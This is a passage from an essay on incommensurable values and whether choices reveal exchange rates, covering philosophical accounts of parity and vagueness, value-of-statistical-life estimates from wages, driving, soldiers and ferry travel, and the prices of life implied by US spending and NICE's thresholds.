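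An observer who treats "almost better" as "better" can get a comparison backwards. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four populations, each larger than the last, who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and a local army band respectively. On every permissible ranking, more listeners can make up for slightly worse music, but no number of listeners can make up for the drop from music to muzak. One ranking puts that drop after Bach, one after Strauss and one after Kenny G. Two of the three rankings therefore put the Strauss population above the Bach population, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the band above Kenny G. An observer who treated each of these majorities as a preference would infer that the band is better than Bach, although all three rankings put Bach above the band. In longer sequences, the same error can arise with majorities of any size short of unanimity.

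Hájek and Rabinowicz use this result to resist what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call the idea of degrees a step forward but argue that it can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

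### Vagueness instead of gaps

The philosopher John Broome thinks apparent gaps in value are cases of vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that ten lives are better than 100 hectares, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. The planner's numbers can also describe this view if each rate from 5 to 20 is treated as one way of making "better" precise. At every rate the lives are better, worse or equally good, so it is true that one of these relations holds, though nothing settles which.

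Broome also argues that there are no unranked cases, only vague ones. Suppose some numbers of lives were unranked against the wetland. It would be vague where the unranked cases stop. At around 20 lives, say, it might be neither true nor false that the lives are better, but plainly false that the wetland is better. Broome thinks this advantage would make the lives better after all. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, quotes his reason: "It takes only the slightest asymmetry" to make one thing exceed another. But then the unranked cases would stop at a sharp boundary, which is hard to believe.

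Chang replies that the principle is plausible only for qualities with units, such as weight. Anyone who extends it to every value assumes that all values are commensurable. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* adds vagueness to a model that keeps the gaps. For example, it could be vague whether the lowest permissible rate is 5 or 6 hectares per life, while 10 is clearly permissible.

Broome's account has the advantage of simplicity, since everyone already accepts that words such as "better" can be vague. But it supports the argument from choices no more than Raz's does. If nothing settles whether a life is worth 7 hectares or 15, the planner's choice cannot reveal which it is.

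### Choosing an option that nothing beats

Amartya Sen argues that choosing between unranked options need not be irrational, because maximising, in his sense, requires only that no other option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every alternative. When the options are completely ranked, maximising and optimising lead to the same choices. But suppose someone could be a lawyer, a clarinettist or a debt collector. She would find either of the first two careers better than the third, but neither law nor music is at least as good as the other. She has no best option, but she can still maximise by choosing either law or music, and she has a reason not to become a debt collector.

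This justifies her choice of law without explaining why she didn't choose music. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, holds that reasons alone cannot explain such choices. He rejects the "rationalist" idea that people typically do whatever they think the strongest reason supports. More often, he believes, their reasons make several options acceptable, and the will determines which one they choose. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, Raz accepts the unwelcome consequence that a person's own view of her reasons will usually not be enough to explain what she does.

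An economist could answer that whatever tipped her toward law was by definition a preference. That would save the second step of the argument from choices but undermine the third. A passing inclination toward law is not a judgement that law is at least as good as music. It may be gone next week, and it may not respond to a change in salary in any regular way, so an observer would need something more stable to calculate an exchange rate.

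Chang, who thinks justified choice depends on comparison, objects that Sen's standard is too weak. If a week at a spa would make your life go better than a camping trip, you have most reason to choose the spa, and if they would be equally good, you have enough reason to choose either. If no such relation holds between them, she thinks nothing could justify choosing one over the other.

She uses the term "covering value" for the respect in which someone compares the options. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but it is not simply better. An observer who doesn't know the covering value can misread a choice, such as that of the judge who decided the piano prize on phrasing.

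If options could only be better, worse or equal, Chang's standard would rule out justified choice in many hard cases, so she needs the fourth relation, parity. Her argument for it starts from the judgement that Mozart and Michelangelo are neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

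The premise about small differences is open to doubt. At the edge of the planner's range, one life fewer can turn a better option into an unranked one. Someone who accepts that a small change can remove a ranking may think it can remove comparability too. But the argument from choices fails whether or not Chang is right. Options on a par are comparable but unranked, so a choice between them does not reveal an exchange rate.

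Sen's standard looks weakest when the choice affects other people. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot describes a disease with a severe form and a milder one, 500 patients with each, and a budget that covers 500 treatments. The severe patients have the greater need, but each would gain only one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted for health, while each of the milder patients would gain two. Sen has written that there may be no problem in deciding between distinct values when our weights for them are "clear enough". Boot replies that the problem is finding the right weights.

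Suppose officials may count a QALY for a severe case as anywhere from one to four times as important as a QALY for a milder one. Treating the severe cases is then worth between 500 and 2,000 of the milder patients' QALYs, while treating the milder cases is worth 1,000, so the two policies are unranked. Sen's standard permits both, because it requires only that no other policy be better. That may satisfy someone choosing her own career, but the 500 patients who go without treatment could fairly ask for a stronger justification. Boot calls such decisions incompletely justified. Health officials therefore have a good reason to adopt and publish a rate for weighing severe cases against milder ones, even if neither they nor the public had one before.

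*Incomparability Implies Nihilism*, a blog post, raises a more sweeping objection. Driving to the shop has ripple effects that eventually change which billions of people are born. If many of those people's lives are unranked against the lives they replace, then the results of driving are unranked against the results of staying at home. The same goes for almost everything anyone does, so no small act would be good or bad.

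A defender of unranked options can reply by comparing prospects instead of results. The driver has no idea which way the ripples will go, so at each permissible rate the ripples' expected value is the same whether she drives or stays at home. If driving also does a little good, it has the higher expected value at every rate. The philosopher Caspar Hare reaches a similar verdict about simpler gambles and calls it "taking the sugar". This reply requires rejecting Negative Dominance, because the actual result of driving may be no better than any result of staying at home.

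### Refusing to trade

Raz also argues that valuing some goods partly consists in refusing to trade them. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, tests this with a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Raz would expect a friend to refuse and to resent the offer. He thinks the refusal expresses a belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and that only people with this belief can have friends. He rejects the explanation that friendship is worth more than money, because people should then be willing to pay cash for a friend, and they are not. On his view, someone who says that money matters more to him makes no mistake, but has disqualified himself from friendship.

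Raz knows that people give up friendships for money indirectly, for example by moving away for a better-paid job. Many people also accept higher wages for work that exposes them to carcinogens, although most would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. Raz thinks that a direct sale symbolises a lack of respect in a way that taking the job does not. If he is right, the builder's extra $1,000 a year shows what risk she will accept as part of a job, but not what she would charge if someone offered to buy her safety outright.

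Chang makes several objections. A true friend can surely believe that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. It would also be strange if your answer to a philosophical question could determine whether you had ever had any friends. And incomparability is symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable cannot express a higher regard for friendship.

Her most relevant objection here is that a complete ranking could produce the same refusals. Suppose someone ranks avoiding any direct exchange first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. That person will refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz had already considered this ranking. He accepted that it is consistent with what people choose (the as-if reading) but denied that it represents how they actually value things (the psychological reading).

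Chang seems right that friends need not believe in incomparability. But in her alternative explanation, a person who refuses the exchange also cares about the exchange itself. An observer who tries to infer a price from the refusal, but records only the friendship and the million dollars, will therefore put too high a price on the friendship.

Elizabeth Anderson believes that norms can settle a choice without comparing what the options are worth. In her example, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. One norm might be that friendship never entitles a friend to ask you to let your mother die. The woman could then decide what she owes each of them without weighing one against the other. An observer who saw only that she saved her mother might conclude that the mother had the higher value, even though the woman had not compared the two.

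Anderson also argues against hidden rankings like Regan's. She thinks that a value judgement with no practical use is neither true nor false. So if there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, there is no fact about how they rank. Her example is the project of ranking every work of art by its intrinsic aesthetic value, which she finds foolish and boring.

Chang answers that almost any comparison could be useful to somebody. The judge of a youth art contest might have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, and their aesthetic merits could be one factor in the decision. This is an effective reply to Anderson, who makes usefulness the test, but it doesn't establish Regan's view, because a judge can need an answer that doesn't exist.

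Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, doubts that reflection on such examples can settle the matter. He thinks people presuppose incommensurability when they accept morality as they know it, and he connects full commensurability with a world in which everything is replaceable. If a careless driver killed your wife in such a world, someone could supply a copy of her at no cost, and you would have had no reason to be attached to her in particular. This may be a good reason to keep believing in incommensurability, but it is not evidence about how people choose.

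The small-improvement test separates unranked options from equally good ones, and experimenters can look for the difference in what people choose. This answers an objection critics can raise, that this distinction, too, has no practical importance if people pick the same way in both cases. The dissertation *Value, Commensurability, and Practical Reason* similarly defines commensurability by the patterns of choice that a person's reasons support.

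### Rates that people create by choosing

Regan and Raz disagree about whether options always have an order, but neither treats the order as something a person creates by deliberating. Other philosophers do, and Henry Richardson's chapter *Value incommensurability* (1994) describes the dilemma they want to escape. If values are commensurable, it seems that a rational person should simply maximise. If they are not, it often seems impossible to deliberate rationally about what to aim for.

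Elijah Millgram treats commensurability as a result of deliberation rather than something deliberation requires. In his view, people work out how much different things matter to them by making decisions and learning from what follows. D'Agostino (2003), in *Incommensurability and Commensuration*, draws on psychology, sociology, law and economics to explain how choosers learn to make trade-offs. Institutions have a strong interest in this learning because, as D'Agostino points out, many modern methods of government depend on options being comparable.

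The planner might develop a rate through her decisions. She starts with a range of 5 to 20 hectares per life and chooses to save ten lives rather than 100 hectares of wetland. She then thinks the decision over and resolves to stand by it, which rules out rates below 10. Later she keeps 100 hectares of wetland when she could have saved seven lives, and stands by that too, which rules out rates above about 14. After a few more decisions, she may have something close to a single rate. An observer who assumed from the start that she had one will now predict her choices well. But her first choice did not reveal that rate, and if she had kept the wetland instead, she might have ended up with a rate of 7.

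One reason for a person to stick with an arbitrary first choice is that using one rate avoids waste. Chang suggests that commitment can create another. When two options are on a par and her existing reasons don't settle the choice, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to stick with it. Broome, by contrast, thinks that someone who chose law over music may later take up a slightly worse musical career without being irrational, as long as she disowns her earlier choice. He is puzzled by a person who endorses both decisions at the same time.

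A defender of hidden rankings will say that the planner discovered her rate as she went along, and sometimes that is the natural description, for example if she visits a marsh and realises she has been underestimating it. But people with the same values and the same information should tend to discover the same thing. Two planners might both start with a range of 5 to 20, consider the same evidence with equal care, and settle on 7 and 12. If each finds the other's rate perfectly reasonable, it is more natural to say that they made their rates than that they discovered them.

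## Market evidence: the value of a statistical life

Workers often choose between money and safety when they take jobs, and economists have used these choices since the 1970s to estimate exchange rates between the two. The idea behind the estimates comes from Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Schelling observed that strangers send small change to help a sick six-year-old who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone donates when the lack of a sales tax makes hospitals across Massachusetts slightly worse and a few more patients die. He argued that a government deciding whether to fund the hospitals can ask what a small reduction in risk is worth to the people who would benefit from it, without working out what a person is worth.

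### From a small risk to a price per death

The builder's extra $1,000 a year, divided by her extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, came to $10 million per expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead starts from what people would pay for safety. In the example in its *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. That is also $10 million per expected death. EPA warns that the figure doesn't estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

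The standard theory explains why the figure doesn't stretch that far. Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, let death have a utility of zero, and let p be the risk of death. A worker's expected utility is then (1 − p)u(w). If her risk rises very slightly, the extra wealth she needs to be as well off as before, per unit of risk, is

u(w) / [(1 − p)u′(w)],

where u′(w) is the utility she gets from one more dollar. Her rate therefore depends on how much wealth she has and how much risk she already bears.

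Suppose a worker has $1 million, initially faces no risk, and has utility u(w) = 1 − 1/(11w), where w is her wealth in millions of dollars. More money always makes her better off, but no amount can raise her utility above 1.

| Added risk of death | Smallest sum she would accept | Sum per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $112,000 | $11 million |
| 1 in 20 | $1.1 million | $22 million |
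| 9 in 100 | $90 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | No sum is enough | No finite figure |

This worker measures everything on one scale, yet no payment would persuade her to accept a 10% risk of death, let alone certain death. Someone can consistently say that no sum could make up for losing her life and still take a slightly dangerous job for extra pay. But her refusal to sell her life isn't evidence that life and money are incommensurable, because a person with a complete set of exchange rates could refuse too.

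### Wage regressions and official figures

Employers rarely offer someone two jobs that differ only in pay and risk, so economists usually estimate the premium from differences among many workers. The basic regression is

wᵢ = α + βpᵢ + γXᵢ + εᵢ,

where wᵢ is worker i's annual wage, pᵢ is the yearly risk of death in her job, Xᵢ is a list of other things that affect pay, and εᵢ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the value of a statistical life. If β is $10 million, an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with an extra $1,000 of pay.

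That reading of β is correct only if the regression holds fixed everything else that affects pay and varies with risk. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, lists the practices that Mrozek and Taylor recommended in an earlier review, which include controlling for the worker's occupation, union status and region, other features of the job, and the risk of non-fatal harm. Jobs with a higher risk of death also tend to have a higher risk of injury, so a regression that leaves out injuries will count pay for the risk of injury as pay for the risk of death, and β will be too high.

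Skill can bias the estimate the other way. An engineer earns more than a roofer and is also safer at work, partly because people who can earn high pay give up some of it for better working conditions. If the regression doesn't account for skill, dangerous jobs will seem to pay less because of the danger. Ashenfelter (2006), in *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*, cites a study by Black and Kniesner in which more than half of the specifications gave a negative relation between wages and fatal risk, which taken literally would mean that workers accept lower wages in order to face more risk.

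Economists have tried to reduce the bias from unobserved skill by following the same workers over time. According to Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, this worked but drew attention to other biases. One possible source is that some jobs are better overall than others. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, argue that these differences distort the estimated price of any one job feature. For example, a worker lucky enough to find a job that is both safe and well paid hasn't given up any wages for safety.

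Banzhaf sought a single estimate for the United States by combining earlier meta-analyses and reviews, which relied mostly on wage studies. Their average estimates ranged from $4.3 million to $13.8 million. He assigned each source a weight, then repeatedly drew a source at random according to the weights and a value from that source's distribution. The central result was $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. He chose the weights using his own judgement and provides code so that readers can substitute theirs.

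He also objects that one of the meta-analyses excluded negative estimates. The true value is surely not negative, but if it is small, a noisy study will sometimes produce a negative estimate. Analysts who throw out implausibly low results but keep implausibly high ones will get an average that is too high.

US agencies now use figures above Banzhaf's central one, though much of the gap reflects later prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts must update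 to the year of their analysis. In January 2026, however, EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles (The Regulatory Review, *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*, 2026).

Agencies set these numbers in good part by convention. HHS starts from a literature review that gave a midpoint of $9.0 million for 2013, then adjusts for inflation and assumes that the value rises in proportion to real earnings. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, compared studies from around the world and found that 10% more income went with a value only 5% or 6% higher. EPA's figure rests on studies published between 1974 and 1991, and the agency tells analysts to apply it whatever the age or income of the people at risk. A single figure for everyone may well be the fairest policy, but it doesn't describe how those people choose.

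### Drivers, soldiers and air travellers

Some economists have looked for cases where the risk changes for reasons that have little to do with the people facing it. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 of the 47 states with such highways did so. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated that the higher limit increased speeds by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average hourly wage. Because the states accepted this trade, Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat that figure as an upper bound on what a statistical life was worth to those states.

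The same people gained the time and bore the risk, which is the advantage of this design. But the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. In Ashenfelter's later summary, the estimate for rural interstates alone was $1.6 million when the analysis used proportional changes in travel time and deaths, and $5.9 million when it used the raw quantities. Adding other roads for comparison produced estimates from $1.1 million to $8.9 million.

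The dollar figure also depends on a second exchange rate, between time and money. The states actually accepted one death for every 125,000 hours, or about 14 years, of driving time saved. Someone who dies with 40 years left loses about 350,000 hours. Perhaps drivers value an hour saved today far more than an hour of life decades from now, or perhaps state officials didn't foresee how many more people would die. Ashenfelter thinks the states understood the trade-off, though he concedes that the evidence isn't conclusive.

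Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, studied about 430,000 US soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to reenlist. The army offered bonuses that varied by occupation and changed at irregular intervals, and soldiers could not negotiate them. Death rates also varied, because the period began in peacetime and included the worst years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

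In the main analysis, an extra $1,000 for a four-year term raised the chance that a soldier would reenlist by 0.46 percentage points. One more expected death per 1,000 soldiers over the four years lowered that chance by about 0.26 points. About $565 per soldier would therefore offset the extra risk, or $565,000 per expected death. Most versions of the analysis gave averages between $500,000 and $900,000, roughly a tenth of the usual figures for American civilians.

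The rates behind those averages vary widely. For men in combat occupations, the estimated rate was $180,000 when the four-year risk of death was 1 in 1,000, $370,000 when it was 8 in 1,000, and $2.02 million when it was 24 in 1,000. The rate rises with risk, as it does for the worker in the table, but far more steeply. Men in noncombat occupations had a rate of $2.8 million at a risk of 8 in 1,000, more than seven times the rate for men in combat occupations at the same risk. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that people who mind risk less choose the riskier jobs.

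*Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2016) also reports differences between groups. The main airport of Sierra Leone lies across a wide estuary from the capital, Freetown, and travellers had to cross by ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter, depending on what was running. León and Miguel surveyed 561 travellers about 1,793 trips. Past accidents implied 18.41 deaths per 100,000 passenger trips by helicopter, 4.43 by ferry, 3.88 by hovercraft and 2.55 by water taxi.

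A comparison of two boats shows how a price on risk can be inferred from such choices. The water taxi cost $38 more than the cheapest ferry ticket and was 55 minutes faster, counting the ferry passengers' bus ride. If a traveller's time is worth $30 an hour, the water taxi costs her a net $10.50 more, or about $560,000 per expected death avoided. If her time is worth $13 an hour, the figure is about $1.4 million. If travellers knew the risks and cared only about money, time and risk, choosing the ferry would imply that the first valued avoiding an expected death at less than $560,000, but that the second valued it only at less than $1.4 million.

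León and Miguel analysed all the options together and controlled for travellers' opinions of comfort, noise, crowding and similar features. They estimated an average value of a statistical life of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for others. Without those controls, the estimates were $295,000 and $1.01 million. The Africans in the sample were mostly well educated and had high incomes by local standards, but they earned less on average than the other travellers and were more inclined to believe that fate governs their lives. These two differences together accounted for about a third of the gap between the groups.

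### What accepting a risk reveals

The evidence shows that people do not give safety absolute priority over money. Anyone who did would take the safest option available at any price. People trade safety for money even when the danger is large enough to notice, and not only because they ignore tiny risks. Greenberg and colleagues found a finite rate of exchange between the two even for soldiers who faced a risk of 24 in 1,000, in a job where news of deaths was part of daily life.

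An extra $1,000 changed the decision of fewer than one soldier in 200. The estimated exchange rate between money and risk therefore comes from soldiers who were close to reenlisting or leaving, and it reveals little about the many who would have made the same choice anyway.

In a labour market, the premium also depends on the number of dangerous jobs. Ashenfelter makes this point with two types of worker. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 600 workers would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500, that 400 others would want $2,000, and that every dangerous job has to pay the same premium. If there are 300 dangerous jobs, employers can fill them by offering a $500 premium, and an economist will estimate $5 million per expected death. If there are 700, employers have to offer $2,000 to fill the last hundred, and the estimate will be $20 million. The workers' preferences are the same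 in both cases, and the average amount they require is $11 million per expected death.

Greenberg and colleagues raise a similar objection to the standard wage regression. Workers of each type choose the job that suits them best at the going wages, so the regression line connects the choices of different people. Its slope is an average of the rates at which they trade pay for risk, at the risk levels they chose. It doesn't show how much extra pay any one of them would want to move to a much more dangerous job. For example, a nervous clerk might stay a clerk because the extra pay miners earn is far less than she would want for becoming one.

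Travellers' knowledge of the risks also matters. In Sierra Leone, 63% of travellers correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous way to cross. But 60% thought the ferry was the safest, though it had the second-worst record, and only 7% picked the water taxi, which had the best. Among those who took the ferry, 84% gave safety as a reason. A traveller who pays less for what she believes is the safer boat isn't knowingly trading safety for money, so her choice can't reveal how much money she would want in exchange for less safety. León and Miguel found similar results for Sierra Leoneans, who had probably heard more about the accidents, and for other Africans. That is some reassurance about the average, but most ferry passengers still thought they were choosing the safer boat.

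For wages to show how a worker values risk, she must also be able to refuse the risky job. Suppose that a roofer's only alternative is unemployment, which would leave her $30,000 a year worse off. If she takes a job with a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, her choice shows only that she would accept the risk for $30,000 or less, a rate of at most $300 million per expected death. If the job pays no more than a safe job she couldn't get, an economist who compares the two wages and assumes she could have taken either will wrongly conclude that she needs no extra pay to accept the risk.

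### Known and unknown victims

John Broome objected to the whole approach in a 1978 article, *Trying to Value a Life*. Economists often judge a public project by whether those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. For example, a town of 10,000 might plan a tunnel whose construction will kill one resident. If everyone knows who the victim will be, no sum can compensate her, so the project fails the test. If nobody knows, each resident may accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and the death counts as a cost of $10 million. Broome thought that since one person will die in either case, not knowing who it will be should not make the project acceptable.

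Economists who replied to him, including Michael Jones-Lee, defended judging a project by what people would accept before they know how it will turn out. Everyone makes their own decisions that way when they cross a road or take a job. If a government had to treat every foreseeable death as an infinite cost, it could hardly build anything large, including the roads and hospitals that nearly everyone wants.

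That seems a good answer when a project spreads a small risk evenly, because each resident can agree to it in advance for her own reasons. It is less convincing when a few people bear most of the danger. If everyone affected is like the worker in the table, the compensation for one expected death is $10 million when 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk, and $22 million when 20 people each face a 1-in-20 risk. When ten people each face a 1-in-10 risk, no sum is enough. A government that uses $10 million in every case will approve some projects that the people most at risk would never have agreed to.

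Even where the economists are right, they have only justified a price for bearing risk. They haven't shown that the life of the person who dies in the tunnel was worth $10 million to her or anyone else, so their answer doesn't directly support the evaluative reading.

### Workers without a precise rate

The market data may not even show that each worker has her own rate. Suppose 10,000 workers all have the same range of permissible rates, from $5 million to $20 million per expected death. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, they will refuse any premium below $500 and accept any above $2,000. Between those figures, they rank neither taking the job nor turning it down above the other, and a friend's remark or a passing mood may decide which they do. Suppose also that the chance of accepting rises steadily with the premium, so that nobody accepts at $500, half accept at $1,250 and everyone accepts at $2,000.

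If employers make each worker one offer, an economist will find exactly the same pattern as in a population where every worker has a precise rate and those rates are spread evenly between $5 million and $20 million. The estimated average will be $12.5 million in both cases. In the models used by Greenberg et al. and by León and Miguel, a person's choice depends on money, risk and a random term. Economists usually take that term to represent things they can't observe about the person or the options, but it could equally represent whatever decides the choice when a person has no ranking.

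Like the planner who weighed lives against wetland, a worker with a range could accept one offer and turn down a slightly better one a month later without having changed her values. Repeated offers could therefore help to tell the two populations apart. If workers have precise rates, everyone who accepts a premium of $1,250 will also accept $1,400, whereas if they have ranges, only 60% of those who accepted $1,250 would accept $1,400 if the choice came up again after their moods had changed. A believer in precise rates could still attribute the reversals to inattention, much as Sardo attributes apparent incommensurability to missing information. Ordinary markets also seldom provide such a clean comparison. León and Miguel recorded more than one trip for most of their travellers, but the boats on offer changed between trips, and few workers who take a dangerous job get the same offer again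 with slightly better pay.

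## Budget evidence: what public spending implies about the price of a life

Governments also trade safety for money, and they record their decisions. As with the hypothetical road improvements in Ohio, each measure that officials fund or reject sets a bound on their price for a year of life. A government that spent efficiently and cared only about saving years of life would use one price, at least for projects that are small relative to its budget. If a government's decisions imply very different prices, it may be saving fewer lives than it could, it may have other goals, or nobody may be choosing for the government as a whole.

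### What 587 life-saving measures cost

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, searched published economic analyses for measures that reduce the chance of premature death in the United States. They found 587, from vaccinations to airplane safety rules. They divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved and, where they could, revised the published figures to make them comparable.

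Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control. The median for toxin control was almost 150 times the median for medicine.

*Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981), an earlier comparison of 57 programmes, also found striking disparities between agencies. Within a broad range, the dollar value an analyst gave to averting a death usually made no difference to the policy conclusion. Even sensible decisions about such programmes would therefore show only roughly what price they imply.

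Tengs and John Graham then asked what a better allocation could achieve. They took 185 measures with national data, which cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. According to the World Bank's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006), they found that the same money could have saved twice as many years of life. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". They estimated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year, or the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. The saving can exceed the original spending because some measures save more money than they cost.

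### What anyone actually adopted

These figures are costs, and a cost implies a price only when someone has decided whether to pay it. If officials reject a measure, its cost is an upper bound on the price they put on a life. If nobody considered the measure, we can't infer that price from its cost.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2002) checked the original analyses to see which measures had taken effect. She found that nine of the ten costliest measures in the larger study were toxin controls, and that no agency ever implemented any of them. The costliest, a control on chloroform from paper mills, came to $99 billion per year of life, and no agency even proposed it. EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the reallocation study.

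This also weakens the reallocation result, since a government can't move money that nobody is spending. Tengs replied that experts thought some controls might be partly in use even though EPA had never required them. She also said the study assumed that only 20 of its 185 measures had not been implemented at all. Heinzerling calculates that the study must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental measures that never took effect as partly or fully in force. Heinzerling doubts that firms would voluntarily pay so much for controls that mostly benefit other people, and that seems right.

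Her criticism doesn't show that spending was consistent. Writing for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs described emission controls at phosphorus plants that cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. If regulators required those controls and knew what they cost, they paid far more than the typical price of a medical measure. But showing that the regulators themselves were inconsistent would require finding a cheaper measure that they could have adopted and turned down. Moving money around within EPA would have produced less than 2% of the gain that Tengs and Graham found, so most of the potential gain lay outside the agency's control.

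### England's stated price

England offers a cleaner test because the National Health Service (NHS) pays for most care and uses a published rate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS should fund, partly by comparing their cost with the QALYs, or health-weighted years of life, that they produce. In 2026 its standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE applies the new range only when it appraises medicines and other health technologies, and it also considers factors other than cost.

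The threshold does affect decisions. In draft guidance in September 2026, NICE rejected lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. NICE accepted that the drug reduces the risk of HIV more than existing pills do, but did not consider it a cost-effective use of NHS money (Bone, 2026, *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*).

Yet the British government uses several other figures for the same unit of health:

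| Figure per QALY | What it represents |
|---|---|
| About £13,000 | Estimated cost of gaining one more QALY from existing NHS care |
| £15,000 | The health department's allowance for care the NHS gives up |
| £25,000 to £35,000 | NICE's standard threshold |
| £70,000 | The Treasury's value for a QALY |
| £100,000 to £300,000 | NICE's threshold for treatments for ultra-rare diseases |

The Treasury and health department figures appear in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, an article by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association. The £13,000 estimate comes from a study of NICE's threshold by Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015). They compared how much local health bodies spent on different diseases with how many people died of them, and estimated a figure of £12,936 per QALY, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000.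 According to *Health Opportunity Costs*, which reviews their method, they could detect effects on mortality in only 11 of the 23 disease areas. The estimate therefore rests partly on assumptions about areas such as mental health, where most care improves people's lives without lengthening them.

Some of the gaps in the table are compatible with a single set of values. The Treasury's £70,000 is meant to be what a QALY is worth, whereas £13,000 is what it costs the health service to produce one more on its current budget. If both are right, the country would gain from spending more on health, but the health service isn't contradicting itself. The lower figure, like the hospital administrator's price per life, reflects how scarce money is.

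The gap between £13,000 and NICE's threshold is harder to defend, because both apply to the same budget. A medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes money from care that would have produced about 2.3 QALYs. Prevention offers a newer comparison like Tengs's. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill list stop-smoking programmes that cost at most £6,875 per QALY, most of which save the NHS money. They see a large unmet need for such care, while the NHS pays up to five times as much per QALY for new drugs.

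*BEYOND THE MARGIN* (2026) puts the average cost of an NHS QALY at £30,300 to £44,150. A defender of the threshold can't answer the objection with this average, because a new medicine displaces care at the margin. A better defence would be that the marginal estimate is wrong, which is possible.

In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) trace the original threshold range to the judgement of those who set up the system, who had no estimate of what the NHS would give up. The range was not based on a finding about what anyone was willing to pay. The paper attributes the recent increase to pressure from the US government during trade talks and to drug companies' warnings that they might invest elsewhere. In return for paying more for medicines, Britain secured three years of tariff-free access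 to the American market for its drugs and medical devices. NICE says the new thresholds aim to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy.

The official price of a QALY rose by £5,000 without any sign that officials had come to value health more. The increase also helped secure terms on tariffs and investment, so the threshold is not simply the public's exchange rate between health and money.

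Whether the deal was worth it is a separate dispute. Cross and colleagues estimate that it will cause about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036, because the money will come out of other NHS care. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* replies that this estimate depends on the marginal cost of health, which is uncertain, and leaves out the deal's benefits. Cross and colleagues also calculate that extra spending on existing NHS services would avert a death for every £153,000. That figure is far below wage-based values of a statistical life. But it is an estimate of what the NHS can achieve with a little more money, not of what anyone would pay to avoid a risk, so it doesn't show that the British place a low value on life.

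### Working backwards from taxes

Budgets also redistribute income, so an observer can ask how much a government values a euro for a poor person compared with a euro for a rich one. Economists call these values welfare weights. They can infer the weights from an existing tax system by finding those that would make it the best one. This inverse method reverses the usual theory of taxation, which derives the best tax system from given weights.

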